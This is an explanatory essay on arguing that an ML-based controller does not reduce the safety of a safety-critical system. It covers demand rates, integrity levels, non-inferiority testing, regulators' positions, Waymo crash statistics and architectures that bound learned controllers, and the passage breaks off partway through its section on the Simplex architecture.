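# Showing that a machine-learning component does not make a safety-critical control system less safe

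## Safety cases, and why learned components are hard to fit into them

A safety-critical control system is one whose failure can injure people or damage the environment, such as a reactor shutdown system, an aircraft's flight controls or a car's brakes. Programmers have traditionally written the software in these systems as explicit rules, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Operators want learned components because they may run a process more efficiently or do jobs for which nobody knows how to write the rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. Often a system without the learned component already exists and works acceptably, so someone has to show that adding it will not make the system less safe.

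Engineers usually set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer splits a claim about the whole system into narrower and narrower claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test record or a calculation. Test results alone are not enough, because the writer must also argue that the test conditions resemble those in actual use.

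A safety case draws on a longer process, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) divides into eight steps. Engineers analyse the hazards, assess the risk of each, work out mitigations and write safety requirements. They then design the system, verify and validate it, monitor and maintain it in service, and document or certify the result. Verification means checking the system against its requirements, so engineers must be able to write down what a component should do before they can verify it.

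### Hazards, demands and failure probabilities

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. In an invented example, with invented numbers, a storage tank must not overfill. A conventional controller reads the liquid level and moves the inlet valve to hold the level near a set point. On average, it fails to do so 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, perhaps because a sensor drifts or the inflow surges, and the level climbs to a fixed trip point. A separate protection system then takes over. It is a hard-wired trip, built from relays without software, and has its own level switch and shut-off valve.

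An event in which the protection system must act to prevent a hazard is a demand. The tank's controller therefore places 0.1 demands a year on the trip. The trip's probability of failure on demand (pfd), meaning the chance that it fails when called on, is 0.001. Multiplying the two gives the expected frequency of overfilling:

0.1 demands per year × 0.001 failures per demand = 0.0001 overfills per year

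That is one overfill in 10,000 years. The owner now wants to replace the conventional controller with a learned one and leave the trip as it is.

The multiplication is valid only if the controller and the trip fail independently. If both read the same level sensor and the sensor stuck at a low value, the controller would keep filling the tank and the trip would never fire. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore expects protection systems to be sufficiently independent of control systems, and designers to account for anything the two share, including power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures.

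The controller sets the demand rate, so replacing it can change the risk even if the trip stays the same. A learned controller that let the level reach the trip point once a year would raise the expected overfills to 0.001 a year, ten times the old figure, even though the trip was as reliable as before. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe a less obvious example in *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024). An AI system analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which trips the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems face more demands. The AI system does not act directly on the reactor, so a quick assessment would put its failure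 in the category with little or no effect on safety.

A pfd suits a system that rarely has to act. For a system that works all the time, such as the level controller, the natural measure is a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per unit of operation, usually per hour. HSE classes protection that has to act at most once a year as low-demand mode, which is measured by a pfd, and anything that has to act more often as high-demand or continuous mode, which is measured by an hourly failure rate.

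### Integrity levels, and what they ask of ordinary software

The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems and has offshoots for process plant, nuclear plant and machinery. It grades each safety function, such as "stop the inflow when the level reaches the trip point", by a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. The whole chain from sensor to valve has to meet the function's SIL. The instrument makers Pepperl+Fuchs and PR electronics both publish the numerical bands for each SIL.

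| Level | Low demand: pfd | Low demand: risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

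Risk reduction is the reciprocal of the pfd. In an example from the publisher's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022), a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 (SIL 1) lowers this to about once in 800 years, without making the accident any less severe.

On this scale the tank's trip, with a pfd of exactly 0.001, is at the strictest edge of SIL 2. The conventional controller fails 0.1 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is slightly too often for SIL 1, the lowest level. That rate was chosen deliberately, because HSE lets an engineer claim a rate no better than 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system and treats any controller with a better claimed rate as a safety system. So the learned controller has to match a fairly modest rate, but it is difficult to show that it does.

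For hardware, engineers can often estimate a part's failure rate from records of how similar parts wear out. Software does not wear out. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever the triggering conditions occur, and a second copy running alongside it fails at the same moment. The standard's term for this is a systematic failure, as opposed to a random hardware failure, and IEC gives systematic failures as the reason for having integrity levels. Developers cannot look up a program's failure rate on a data sheet, so they have to follow a process for preventing mistakes and catching any that still occur.

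According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the British listing of the draft new edition of the standard's software part, developers must specify each software safety function and work through defined lifecycle phases, using techniques that get stricter as the required integrity rises. They must also use suitable tools, and the standard sets requirements for anyone who later modifies the software. The current edition, IEC (2010), already includes the provisions on tools and modifications.

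Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) sets out a second line of argument that the British nuclear industry adds. Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote the report for ONR. One part of the justification is "production excellence", a demonstration that the developers did everything well from the first specification to commissioning. The other part consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which somebody else thoroughly assesses whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

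Some evidence supports the emphasis on specification. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The investigators attributed 44 per cent of the incidents primarily to the specification and another 20 per cent to changes made after commissioning. Design and implementation, which would include programming errors, accounted for 15 per cent. The sample is small and covers conventional systems, but specification and later change are also where learned components cause the most trouble.

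### What training takes away

To train a level controller by supervised learning, an engineer collects records of levels, inflows and valve positions from a period of good operation. A training program then adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network's outputs match the recorded valve positions. In reinforcement learning, the training program tries out valve movements, usually in a simulator, instead of copying recorded ones. It shifts the weights towards whatever scores higher on a reward function, such as one that rewards a steady level. With either method, the finished controller is a large set of weights chosen by the training program rather than by a person.

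For most of its report, Adelard assumes that training stops before the component goes into service. If the component kept learning, the safety case would have to show that every behaviour it might later acquire is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. The tank's controller is also frozen after training.

The first difficulty is that a learned controller has no complete specification. A conventional controller might set the valve by a formula based on the gap between level and set point and how long that gap has lasted, so a reviewer can calculate the right output for any input and compare it with the actual output. The owner of a learned controller can say that the level should stay below the trip point, but has no independent statement of the right valve position for each level, inflow and recent history. Adelard argues that this problem is inherent in the technology, because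 if people could specify the right behaviour for every input, they could probably build the function without AI. The training data therefore take the place of the specification, but they never cover every input. The National Academies report explains that safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples will produce an output between theirs. If the examples include inflows of 10 and 20 litres a second, the output at 15 is assumed to lie between the outputs for those two. Some learning methods do not reliably behave this way.

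Learned components also lack traceability from requirement to design. In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement such as "close the inlet valve if the level sensor fails" to a paragraph in the design, a few lines of code and a test, and can trace the code back to the requirement it serves. In a neural network, no particular weight represents the sensor-failure rule. Engineers can still analyse the program that runs the network and prove, for example, that it will not crash, but this does not show whether the valve positions are right.

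Adelard concludes from this that it is more practical to treat a frozen network's failures as if they were random. The failures are systematic in principle, because the same input gives the same wrong output every time, but nobody can describe which inputs cause them. So the safety case for a learned component relies more heavily on a measured failure rate than the case for ordinary software does, and has much less design evidence to support it if the measurement is weak.

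Finally, with a learned component, developers lose the ability to predict the effects of a change. A programmer who finds a fault in conventional code corrects the lines responsible, tests the correction, and reruns older tests on whatever those lines could affect. If a learned controller handles sudden surges badly, its developers have to add surge data or change the training method, and then retrain it. Retraining can change the controller's outputs in all conditions, including those the old version handled well. Adelard therefore expects developers to repeat all the testing after such a change, and considers it effectively impossible to remove every error.

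Adelard makes an exception for the simplest models and applications. A level controller for the tank, with four or five inputs, is much closer to that exception than a network that reads camera images with millions of pixels. An engineer can plot the controller's output over large parts of its input range and look for jumps. This does not supply the missing specification or traceability, but it makes the gaps smaller. Conclusions about image recognition therefore may not apply directly to process control.

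### Two kinds of uncertainty

Nobody can predict the tank level exactly, for two reasons. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as minute-to-minute fluctuations in the inflow and noise in the level sensor. A thousand more days of records would describe this scatter more precisely but would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can reduce. If the training records contain no cold start with a half-blocked outlet, neither the controller nor its designers have any basis for predicting the level in that condition, and a few records of such starts would help a lot.

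The boundary between the two depends on what one measures. Some of the scatter in the outflow may come from changes in the liquid's viscosity. This scatter looks like noise until a viscosity sensor is added, after which the controller can learn it.

The same distinction between randomness and ignorance applies to the safety argument. If the level reaches the trip point at random times, on average 0.1 times a year, then a year with a demand and a year without one are both unsurprising. The learned controller has a true rate, which might be 0.03, 0.1 or 2, but the owner does not know it on the day of installation. A safety case can accommodate a good deal of randomness in the plant as long as the rate is low enough, but ignorance about the rate is much harder to accommodate.

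### What regulators say about putting a number on it

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC write in their joint paper that, at present, "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They conclude that it is difficult to trust an AI component to perform a function with any level of integrity, and that the integrity may have to come from the architecture around it. That architecture could include simpler components that limit what the AI can output, or an independent system that deals with the consequences when the AI fails.

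Taken literally, the sentence is too strong, because anyone can run a controller for some years, count the demands and failures, and work out a failure rate. The regulators note that many AI systems change in service, which makes old performance figures obsolete, that the causes of failures are hard to find, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for such complex systems. The first reason does not apply to a frozen level controller. The other two do, though less strongly for a small network than for a large one. These reasons suggest a narrower claim, that there seems to be no accepted way to get from a count of past failures to a rate that will hold in untried conditions, or to one as low as the upper integrity levels require.

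In the final version of its report, from March 2026, Adelard concludes that it is "currently infeasible for an AI component to achieve the same reliability" as conventional software, whether measured by pfd or by failures per year. It bases this on the missing specification and the limits of testing. These are reasons to doubt that anyone could *demonstrate* the reliability, but a component might be very reliable even if nobody could prove it. The distinction hardly matters for a safety case, which can only use what its developers can show.

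Adelard does not rule out AI in plants. British nuclear licensees have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP test), and a component that fails fairly often can still pass if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The three regulators give the example of using AI to take operators out of hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. The risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the operators avoid. The level controller has no such obvious benefit to offset its failures, because it replaces a device that already does the job without exposing anyone to radiation.

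Nuclear bodies have published more since then, most of it exploratory. ONR worked through four industry examples with more than 20 people from ten organisations and published the results in April 2026 as *Regulatory sandboxing*. When it announced the findings in May, ONR (2026) added that they were not a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team would make any future decisions. The same spring, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reported on a project whose participants wrote a mock safety case for AI in the real-time monitoring of nuclear plants, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The regulators' 2024 paper states that it contains neither requirements nor guidance, and Adelard's report is a consultant's advice, so an owner with a good argument for a particular component is free to make it.

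IEC 61508 is also being revised. The final vote on the third edition of its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to *IEC 61508-1 ED3* (2026) in the Genorma standards catalogue. The new text addresses AI through "software technology classes", which come from a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report. They range from class I, which existing functional-safety standards can handle, to class III, for which nobody can yet name a sufficient set of methods. Under the draft in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft only notes that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware the software runs on. A small frozen level controller would plausibly fall in class II, but its owner would have to argue for that.

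Suppose the tank's owner applied the 2024 sentence literally and made no safety claim for the learned controller. The safety case would then have to allow for the level being constantly at the trip point. The trip would be working in continuous mode, and the tank would overfill about as often as the trip failed dangerously. To keep overfills at 0.0001 a year, the trip's dangerous failure rate could be no higher than about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is close to the strictest edge of SIL 3, and the existing trip only meets SIL 2. To keep that trip, the owner needs evidence that the learned controller will trigger it no more than about once in ten years.

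## What "no less safe" means: baseline, measure and margin

A claim of "no less safe" has no definite meaning without a baseline, a measure and a margin, and the choice of each can change the verdict. The tank owner's target of "no more than about once in ten years" reflects all three choices. The baseline is the old controller on the same tank, the measure is demands per year, and the word "about" leaves some margin for a shortfall.

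The best conventional controller now on sale might place only 0.05 demands a year on the trip. A learned controller with 0.08 demands a year would then place fewer than the old controller but more than the new one. For driverless cars, the baseline might be the average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, or it might be a better driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" drivers. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a crash in Santa Monica involving a car from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, at a school drop-off with double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and children in view. Comparing the car with an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired would mostly test reaction time. Phil Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher, prefers a comparison with the careful and competent driver, who would have slowed down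 before any child ran out.

The measure matters just as much. Suppose the old controller handled 100 batches a year and the learned one handles 150 because it settles the level faster. If demands rise from 0.1 to 0.12 a year, the learned controller is 20 per cent worse per year but 20 per cent better per batch. People who live next to the tank are exposed all year, so the yearly figure is the one that matters to them.

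### Rules that compare a new system with an existing one

Several industries already have comparative rules. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites French railway law, which requires safety after a change to be "globally at least equivalent" to what it was before. "Globally" means overall, so a railway could accept slightly more risk at level crossings in exchange for a lower risk of collisions.

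EU railway law restricts the choice of baseline. Under Implementing Regulation 402/2013, a company making a significant change deals with each hazard by following a recognised code of practice, comparing with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar conditions. A learned component may well do the same job through the same interfaces as its predecessor, but any new hazard it introduces has no counterpart in the reference system, so the company has to use one of the other two methods for that hazard.

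For US medical devices, the rule is "substantial equivalence", which Littlewood and colleagues also cite. A manufacturer using the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) procedure must show that a new device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The older device may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one, so small losses of safety could build up over successive comparisons.

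Automated driving usually has no earlier machine to compare against, so human drivers serve as the baseline. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report, calls for a "positive risk balance", which includes the expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers do. Matching human drivers would not be enough. Vehicles could still meet this expectation while causing new kinds of crash, as long as they prevented more of the old kinds.

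### Absolute targets, and why equal safety may not be enough

An absolute target does not depend on the system being replaced. HSE's guidance, for instance, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. European railway practice includes "minimum endogenous mortality", under which a new technical system must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die. A comparative rule can be much less strict than such a target if the old system was dangerous, or much stricter if it was far safer than the target requires.

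ALARP instead requires the owner of a risk to keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that an overfill of the tank would do £50 million of harm, counting injuries. At 0.0001 overfills a year, the expected harm is £5,000 a year. A device that limits the valve's movement would halve the number of demands, and so prevent £2,500 of expected harm a year, or £50,000 over a 20-year life. If the device costs £20,000, the owner has to fit it, even if the learned controller is already exactly as safe as the old one. Even at £100,000 the owner might have to fit it, because British courts excuse the owner only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. At £5 million the owner could refuse.

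Under ALARP, proof of equal safety is useful evidence but is not sufficient. Improvements also tend to be cheaper during a replacement project, because engineers are already rewiring the controls. Meeting ALARP is not sufficient either, because a component can be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous to use, so HSE also sets an upper limit on risk.

### Hazard by hazard, in total, or on balance

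Even with the baseline and measure fixed, people use "no less safe" in three senses. In the strictest sense, no single hazard may get worse. Some designs nearly guarantee this. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing protection system, where the pair fails only on demands that the old system would have failed on. In a looser sense, total expected harm must not rise, even if some hazards get worse. In the third sense, the risks removed must outweigh the risks added, and somebody has to decide how much weight each deserves. The nuclear regulators' case for using AI in glove boxes is a judgement of this third kind.

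The tank can illustrate all three. Suppose that an overfill seriously injures two neighbours on average, and that operators sometimes fall while climbing the tank to check the level by hand. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries per 10,000 years for the old controller and three possible learned ones. The weighted total counts each injury to a neighbour three times, because neighbours neither chose the risk nor get paid for it. HSE takes a similar view and sets limits ten times stricter for the public than for workers.

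| Controller | Operators | Neighbours | Total | Weighted total | No hazard worse? | Total no higher? | Better on balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 | | | |
| Learned A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 | No | Yes | No |
| Learned B | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 | No | No | Yes |
| Learned C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

Controller A needs fewer manual checks but overfills the tank twice as often. This moves risk from the operators to the neighbours and reduces total injuries by a quarter. Controller C halves the number of injuries, but a rule that no hazard may get worse would exclude it. I don't think arithmetic can settle which sense of "no less safe" is right. The owner can at least publish the figures for each group next to the total, because readers can't work them out from the total.

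### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of equal safety

Suppose the owner runs the learned controller for 10 plant-years, perhaps on ten tanks for a year, and sees one demand. The observed rate is 0.1 a year, the same as the baseline, and a statistical test finds no significant difference. But at 95 per cent confidence, one event in ten years is compatible with any true rate from about 0.003 to 0.56 a year, so the learned controller's demand rate could be five times the old one's.

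An ordinary significance test assumes equal rates unless there is strong evidence against them, which a short trial rarely produces. At the old rate, ten plant-years give one demand on average, and the controller would need at least four to be significantly worse at the 5 per cent level. A controller with three times the old rate would have fewer than four demands about 65 per cent of the time. An owner can therefore make a result of "no significant difference" more likely by testing less, even if the controller is worse.

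A non-inferiority test, which statisticians developed for comparing new drugs with established ones, puts the burden of proof the other way round. It starts by assuming that the new controller is worse than the old one by at least the permitted margin, and the controller passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. The owner has to choose three numbers before collecting any data:

- The permitted ratio is 1.5, so the test starts from the assumption that the true rate is at least 0.15 demands a year.
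- The error rate is 5 per cent, one-sided. A controller whose true rate is exactly 0.15 should pass no more than 5 per cent of the time.
- The power is 80 per cent. A controller that is exactly as good as the old one, at 0.1 a year, should pass at least 80 per cent of the time.

When demands arrive at random, the logarithm of a rate estimated from *n* events has a standard error of about 1/√n. Meeting the error rate takes a gap of 1.645 standard errors between the permitted ratio and the estimate, and the power takes another 0.842. The distance between a ratio of 1 and a ratio of 1.5, which is ln 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, therefore has to cover about 2.49 standard errors:

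n ≈ (2.49 / ln 1.5)² ≈ 38 events

At 0.1 demands a year, 38 events take about 380 plant-years. The controller passes if it places 44 or fewer demands on the trip in that time. At a true rate of 0.15 a year, it would place 57 on average and would rarely place 44 or fewer.

One tank would need 380 years for this. A company with 40 similar tanks would need nine and a half, provided it left the controller unchanged throughout. The operating time required depends heavily on the margin. A permitted ratio of 2 needs only about 130 plant-years, and a ratio of 1.2 needs about 1,900. As the permitted ratio approaches 1, the requirement grows without limit, so nobody can show by testing that a merely equal controller is no worse *at all*. A controller that is actually better needs much less testing. If it had half the old rate, it would need roughly 100 plant-years to pass at a ratio of 1.5.

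The calculation treats the old rate as known. If the owner had to estimate it from the same number of plant-years, the test would need about 75 events on each side instead of 38. The calculation also counts demands rather than overfills. At one overfill per 10,000 years, comparing overfills would take 380,000 plant-years. The owner therefore has to measure the controller's failures and rely on the trip staying independent of the controller.

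The owner also has to justify the ratio of 1.5 before seeing the results, because it would allow overfills to rise from one in 10,000 years to one in about 6,700. The next replacement should not get a fresh allowance. Three successive controllers, each with 1.5 times the overfill rate of the last, would bring the rate to 3.4 times the original. Littlewood and colleagues instead have the assessor start with some stated confidence that the new system is no worse than the old.

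### Waymo's driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless taxis have now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

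| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require from operators of automated vehicles, and counts them regardless of who was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper that covered the first 56.7 million miles.

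Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It does not correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. But Waymo may also undercount its own serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only if it has obtained a police report that confirms this, and some reports may not have arrived in time.

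A company's analysis of its own product should have an outside check, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one. It was published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Operators had to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered at least "maybe" for only 22 per cent of the 736 incidents from all companies. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving.

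Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little driving data.

The two analyses agree on the direction of the result but use very different baselines. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, as Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area and did not weight it towards the districts where Waymo drives. A crude stress test is to compare Waymo's own, more inclusive injury rate across all cities, 0.67 per million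 miles, with the lower human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower. The years and cities don't match, but only a large error would reverse the result.

The cyclist data show why the groups need separate figures. Teoh and colleagues found a rate ratio of 1.19 for crashes involving cyclists, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, based on three Waymo crashes. The difference is not significant, but with so wide an interval this is very weak evidence that the rates are equal, and the result would fail a non-inferiority test with a permitted ratio of 1.5. Waymo's larger and later data contain 9 cyclist crashes that caused an injury, against 65 expected. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and motorcyclists also fell by more than 80 per cent, so there is no sign that the cars achieve their lower total by moving risk onto people outside them.

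#### The main criticisms

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect of empty cars across several driverless operators. About 28 per cent of the operators' more severe crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of similar human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44 per cent, so occupancy explained about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by as much as injury crashes. I find this a fairly convincing answer to the claim that empty cars account for the whole fall in injury crashes.

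Deaths are harder to compare. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who points out that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Americans on average drive around 80 million miles per death, which would give 1.6 deaths over the same distance. Waymo looks worse on this simple measure, but two events are too few to distinguish a much better driver from a much worse one. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national figure spreads each death over the mileage of all the vehicles involved.

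Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says that will take a billion miles. The non-inferiority formula gives a similar answer. With a permitted ratio of 1.5, a car half as deadly as average would need about 0.8 billion miles to pass, and one exactly as deadly as average would need about 3 billion.

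Critics also object to the baseline. Teoh and colleagues themselves warn that beating human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive driving. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It does cite an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. Limiting the comparison to recent models accounts for the age of the cars, but it does not exclude impaired, distracted or aggressive drivers.

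Another objection is that the average does not account for differences in the roads driven. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones, and nobody has the mileage data to adjust for this. The record also pools many software versions, so it may not reflect the safety of the current one. In Zipper's article, Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total and that it evaluates each release separately before using it.

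Finally, Koopman would rather count deaths per head of population than per mile, because convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more. Waymo responds that total driving would have to grow by over 80 per cent to cancel out the benefit. For trips that replace human driving, this understates Waymo's case, because at a fifth of the human crash rate the cars would have to drive five times the miles they replaced. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that would not otherwise have happened, prevents no car crash, and every such mile adds some risk.

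## Choosing an architecture that limits what the learned component can do

If the tank's learned controller had to keep demands to no more than 0.1 a year on its own, its owner would need about 30 plant-years without a demand to show with 95 per cent confidence that it did. An engineer can make this easier to show by surrounding the controller with simpler equipment that stops most of its mistakes from bringing the level to the trip point. For nuclear plants, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also favour several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on just one.

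According to Adelard, an applicant can claim that the system can tolerate any failure of the AI, that other parts of the system prevent the hazards the AI could cause, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. An applicant may use different claims for different hazards in the same system.

To claim tolerance, the applicant has to prove that every possible output is safe, whether or not it is correct. The system does not check the output and continues to operate normally whatever it is. The applicant therefore has to know the full range of outputs, which usually means limiting them with conventional software or a physical stop. Adelard's examples include an AI that tunes control settings within a fixed range, provided every combination of settings is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would pass this test, so the applicant must also show that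 the AI does the job better than a conventional device.

A claim of prevention requires more proof. The applicant has to show that a detector will catch the failure early enough for a separate fallback to take over, and that the fallback can reach a safe state from wherever the AI left the system. The applicant also has to show that whatever made the AI fail does not disable the detector or the fallback.

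For the third claim, the applicant has to estimate both the risk removed and the risk added, including the risk to whoever recovers the system after a failure. Adelard doubts that an AI with a marginal benefit on some inputs could support this claim, especially if it introduces new kinds of failure. The tank's controller removes little risk, so its owner has to rely mainly on prevention.

### Where the standards put a learned controller

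The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which supplied technology classes I to III, also covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as on the tank. It grades each application by usage level as well as technology class. Level A is for AI inside a safety function, divided into A1, where the AI can make the decision automatically, and A2, where it cannot, as in diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 make a similar division for AI that engineers use while developing a safety function. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI separated well enough to have no effect on it.

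The tank's controller belongs at level C because it can raise the demand rate on the trip. Hume (2024), in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a UK Atomic Energy Authority presentation, gives demand rate as the example of an indirect effect. Hume also warns against combining an advanced technology class with an advanced usage level. A large network that nobody can analyse might be acceptable at level D but would be very hard to defend at A1.

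The technical report defines terms and considerations but, as Hume notes, has no rules for achieving an integrity level. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 contains requirements for use with existing functional-safety standards, and its scope includes architectures. Part 3 contains worked examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. National bodies can still change a text at that stage, so an owner would be unwise to copy an example from the draft and treat it as final.

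### Hard limits on the output

Comparing designs requires a few more invented figures. The tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, a set point of 3.0 metres and a trip point of 4.0 metres. The inlet valve passes up to 20 litres a second and takes 30 seconds to close from fully open. The outflow varies between 5 and 15 litres a second, but stops if the outlet blocks. In the worst case, with the valve fully open and the outlet blocked, the level rises by 2 millimetres a second. It then takes 500 seconds to rise from the set point to the trip point.

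The simplest protection is a mechanical stop on the valve. If the stop limited the inflow to 12 litres a second, the level would take about 14 minutes to reach the trip point with the outlet blocked, instead of eight. This does not make every output of the learned component safe, because the level still reaches the trip point. A stop at 5 litres a second would prevent overfilling in normal operation, but the tank would run dry whenever the outflow stayed above 5, and the level would still reach the trip point if the outlet were blocked.

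The safe range of valve positions depends on the level and the outflow, but a fixed limit has to suit all conditions. An overflow pipe that could carry 20 litres a second to a second vessel would do better, since no valve position could then overfill the tank. The owner would have to prove the pipe's capacity, keep it clear and show that the second vessel had enough room, but none of that depends on the neural network.

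Limits on individual outputs can also fail when the sequence of outputs is unsafe. Each valve position may be safe, but moving rapidly between positions can wear out the valve or send pressure shocks down the pipe. Adelard warns that learned components can be unusually sensitive to input noise and may oscillate when the true signal is constant. Limiting the valve's speed addresses this, but it also slows the valve when it has to close quickly.

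*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a learned level controller from the chemical industry, presented at a US NRC conference in 2024. Engineers trained an agent to control a tank because they could not use a conventional controller, and once trained it "worked perfectly". This is encouraging evidence of what such a controller can do, but it does not establish a failure rate. For use in a nuclear plant, Bye would first want the controller confined to a limited set of inputs and outputs that engineers can test for the intended use. Bye would also rely on back-up safety systems to deal with the consequences of failure, so the safety claim could rest on those conventional systems instead of on the AI.

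### Switching to a simple controller

A limit that depends on the plant's current state can allow the learned controller much more freedom than a fixed limit. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant and a simple, well-understood controller stands by. A decision module checks the state of the plant and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can put the plant in a state from which the simple one could not recover.

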